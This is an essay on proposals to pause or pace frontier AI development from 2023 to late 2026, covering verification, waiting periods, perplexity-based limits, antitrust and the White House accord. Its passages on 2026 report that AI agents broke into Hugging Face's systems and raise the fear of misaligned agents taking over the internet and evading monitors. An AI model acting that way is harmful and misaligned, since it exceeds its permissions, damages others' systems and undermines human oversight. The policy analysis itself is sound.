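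Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories also wanted governments to set liability rules for harm caused by AI, fund more safety research and create new regulators. Governments could hardly have done all this in six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the halt, which was narrower than many people assumed, would not have covered other AI research or products already on the market.

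The early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a well-known critique of language models objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future systems and neglected harm that AI companies were already causing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, did not sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

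OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but the company did not commit to a halt. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, that July, and Google announced Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, in December.

### Why the laboratories did not stop

The letter was not binding, and it did not name anyone to check compliance, although the signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable". The threshold was also hard to apply. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, and a laboratory cannot be sure how capable a model will be before training it.

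A laboratory that stopped alone would also have fallen behind its competitors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. A joint pause would require several laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had done so. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

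A simple model with invented figures shows how much a pause depends on detecting laboratories that break it. Suppose two laboratories each gain 3 if both stop and 2 if both continue. If only one stops, it gains nothing and the other gains 4. Each laboratory does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue even though they would prefer that both stop.

Now suppose the two laboratories agree to stop, and each will restart immediately if it catches the other cheating. A laboratory that cheats gains 4 if it escapes detection and 2 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is *q*, cheating gains 4 − 2*q* on average, which is less than the 3 from stopping whenever *q* is above one half. A fine that reduced the gain from being caught to 1 would lower the required chance of detection to one third. Reliable checks can therefore sustain a halt without penalties, and penalties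 reduce how reliable the checks need to be, but the 2023 letter provided neither checks nor penalties.

Defenders of the letter reply that it changed the public debate. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said in September 2023 that the letter had more impact than he expected, and pointed to US Senate hearings and Britain's plans for a summit on AI safety. The letter probably made it easier for politicians and researchers to discuss extreme risks openly. But ChatGPT was already attracting attention to AI, so the letter's contribution is hard to estimate.

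Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a different criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling more advanced systems. This is a good argument about technical research, but the signatories also wanted time to write safety protocols and set up oversight. Laboratories and governments could have started on both with the models they had.

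### The proposals of 2026

The first large appeal of 2026 came from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies, who published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. Their statement, quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not yet ask anyone to do so.

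OpenAI supported the letter as a company, and said in a statement that the world might "at some point in the future" need to pace AI's advance (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). A week earlier, it had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Altman said on a podcast that development might have to slow so that society could "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

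Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slowdown to begin, for two reasons. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, if equally misaligned, could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

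His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Altman promised to match it, while Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without making a similar commitment.

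The two companies published more detailed proposals on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also impose a waiting period before a company could use a much stronger model to improve later ones. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

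In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

| Proposal | Trigger | Length | Exit condition | Verifier | Penalty |
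|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No measurable one; shared safety protocols were the aim | None named | None, but governments should impose a halt if laboratories refuse |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Left open | Left open | Left open | Tools still to be developed | None |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Faster AI-driven progress and the Hugging Face attack | No fixed length; he hopes to gain a year or two | Safeguards keep up with capabilities | Embedded evaluators | None in the three steps |
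| Amodei, November 2026 | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could extend it | Time runs out | Embedded evaluators and licensed testers or government agencies | Government could block training or release |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | A model reaches an agreed capability limit | Until the laboratory shows adequate safeguards | Adequate safeguards; the first limit depends on whether people can still monitor models | Not stated | Not stated |

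The two November proposals have opposite defaults. Amodei's waiting period ends on schedule, even if nobody has learned anything about the model, unless an agency extends it or the government blocks the model. Under OpenAI's proposal, a laboratory must stay below the limit until it demonstrates its safeguards. OpenAI's default is more cautious, but it only works if someone sets the limit and judges the demonstration. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

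Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a limit that rises only after a demanding test can still cause a long delay. But Downes will be right if laboratories can raise the limits whenever they feel confident.

### How much time a waiting period would gain

Amodei's waiting period would apply to a company's use of a new model in its own research. Anthropic voluntarily began a much shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted more time to improve the model's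 alignment and the security of its weights.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

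These delays fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait gains about 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, down from 2.6 for a 14-day wait. At the 60-day rate, a one-year delay would need a wait of about 174 days, and probably more because the rate has already fallen. Amodei's proposed agency could extend the wait that far, but companies would press it not to.

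Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar figures from the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The six-week training delay would postpone it by only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates this effect. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland also warns that the uncertainty is large.

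Lifland still welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait as practice. Häggström (2026) is much less impressed in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, which compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop instead of slowing down a little. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. But Anthropic can learn from even a short trial whether its staff follow the rule and how much research it delays.

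Another option is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. This would slow research directly, but companies could relabel the work as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, because they would rather restrict some harmless research than leave a loophole (*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, 2026). The simplest rule would count everything a company does as capabilities work, but then companies would have no reason to move computing power to safety.

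### Perplexity as a speed limit

Any limit on capability needs a way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity in November, and Altman and Brockman adopted the idea. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from large amounts of data. For each token, the model gives a probability to the one that actually comes next. If those probabilities are *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, the loss is

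L = −(1/N) × (log *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + log *p*<sub>N</sub>)

and the perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>, using natural logarithms. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one eighth, its perplexity would be 8. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity and loss are lower.

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up well as a measure while many benchmarks have become too easy. It also captures improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason, though he is unsure it is exactly the right measure.

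Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and released Anthropic's own, but raised three objections. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes them in detail.

The most important objection is that perplexity does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

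Kaplan also objects that companies could easily respond to a limit by changing their training in ways that made the loss look worse without weakening the model. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI development more dangerous without slowing it much.

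A common limit also requires measuring every model with the same test. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's point that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves. An evaluator could make the figures comparable by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently. A company could still deliberately train a model to score badly.

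The two companies disagree less than this exchange might suggest. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss and add a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all four measures at once. But someone would still have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results, for example if a model with ordinary capability scores was unusually good at evading monitors.

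### What outsiders could verify

Embedded evaluators could make these measurements more credible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to let them monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Evaluators could also check whether a company observed a waiting period, because its records should show whether researchers used the new model during it.

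METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early assessment, shows the limits of this arrangement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. That is a reasonable aim for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement.

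A joint slowdown might not require companies to share such evidence with each other. Competitors mainly need a reliable answer to a narrow question, such as whether a company used a model in research before day 60, and an evaluator could publish that answer without revealing how the model works. A broad question, such as whether safeguards are adequate, is harder to settle this way because METR and Anthropic researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.

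### Antitrust law

US companies may also break the law if they agree to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. A good motive may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

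A week after his essay, news broke of a proposed class action by four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown, Lau and colleagues report.

The plaintiffs will need more than similar public statements, because companies can lawfully reach the same decision independently. Altman's promise to match Anthropic concerned access for evaluators, which does not by itself limit what either company produces. A direct agreement not to train models above a certain perplexity would be much riskier. Pachocki's suggestion that each laboratory adopt the common limits individually may reduce that risk, but a court could still find that the laboratories had agreed with each other.

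Congress could remove most of this uncertainty by imposing the waiting period itself or by exempting a supervised agreement from antitrust law. Companies can lawfully lobby together for either. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, but a favourable answer would not stop customers from suing.

### Competition with China

A US law would not bind Chinese laboratories. In an earlier essay, Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would keep going. He now thinks a moderate one is feasible for the United States if it also restricts China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the US advantage allows reasonable precautions, and notes that Amodei supports three bills on chip exports and security.

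Lifland thinks this underestimates the time needed. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

The disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to align superintelligent AI. If alignment takes only a few extra months, the United States can slow down alone and stay ahead. If it takes many years, chip controls are unlikely to provide enough time, and the United States would need an agreement that both countries could verify. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify such agreements, but adds that governments needed decades to build the necessary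 trust and infrastructure.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for AI regulation had led to accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. A few days later, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the industry regulate itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Scientific American had reported similar suspicions in June, when Anthropic discussed a pause days after confidentially filing for a stock market listing.

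Anthropic could benefit from a slowdown. If every company stopped at once, the leader would stay ahead, and large companies can pay for audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones. But the waiting period would mainly affect companies that advance the frontier, so a smaller competitor might catch up while the leader waited. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, whereas a company seeking protection from regulation would normally want the opposite.

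Legislators can support a slowdown without letting Anthropic write the rules. They could exempt small developers, let an independent agency extend the wait, and publish the evidence for each extension. The employees' letter is also harder to attribute to one company's interests, because its signatories worked for several competitors.

### The White House accord

The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to Lau and colleagues, each company promised to set up internal controls and an oversight team, bring in outside auditors, and let an independent committee review the findings.

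These commitments do not require any company to slow down or stay below a capability limit. The accord is not legally binding, though a company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure. Republican senators had blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. California passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, which could help companies and governments find qualified people.

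The accord could still make a later slowdown easier to verify. Once auditors work with all six companies, they could ask each one when it finished training its latest model and when its researchers first used it. Anthropic's 14-day wait would be a good first test, because the auditors could check it against the company's records and publish the result without revealing anything useful to competitors.
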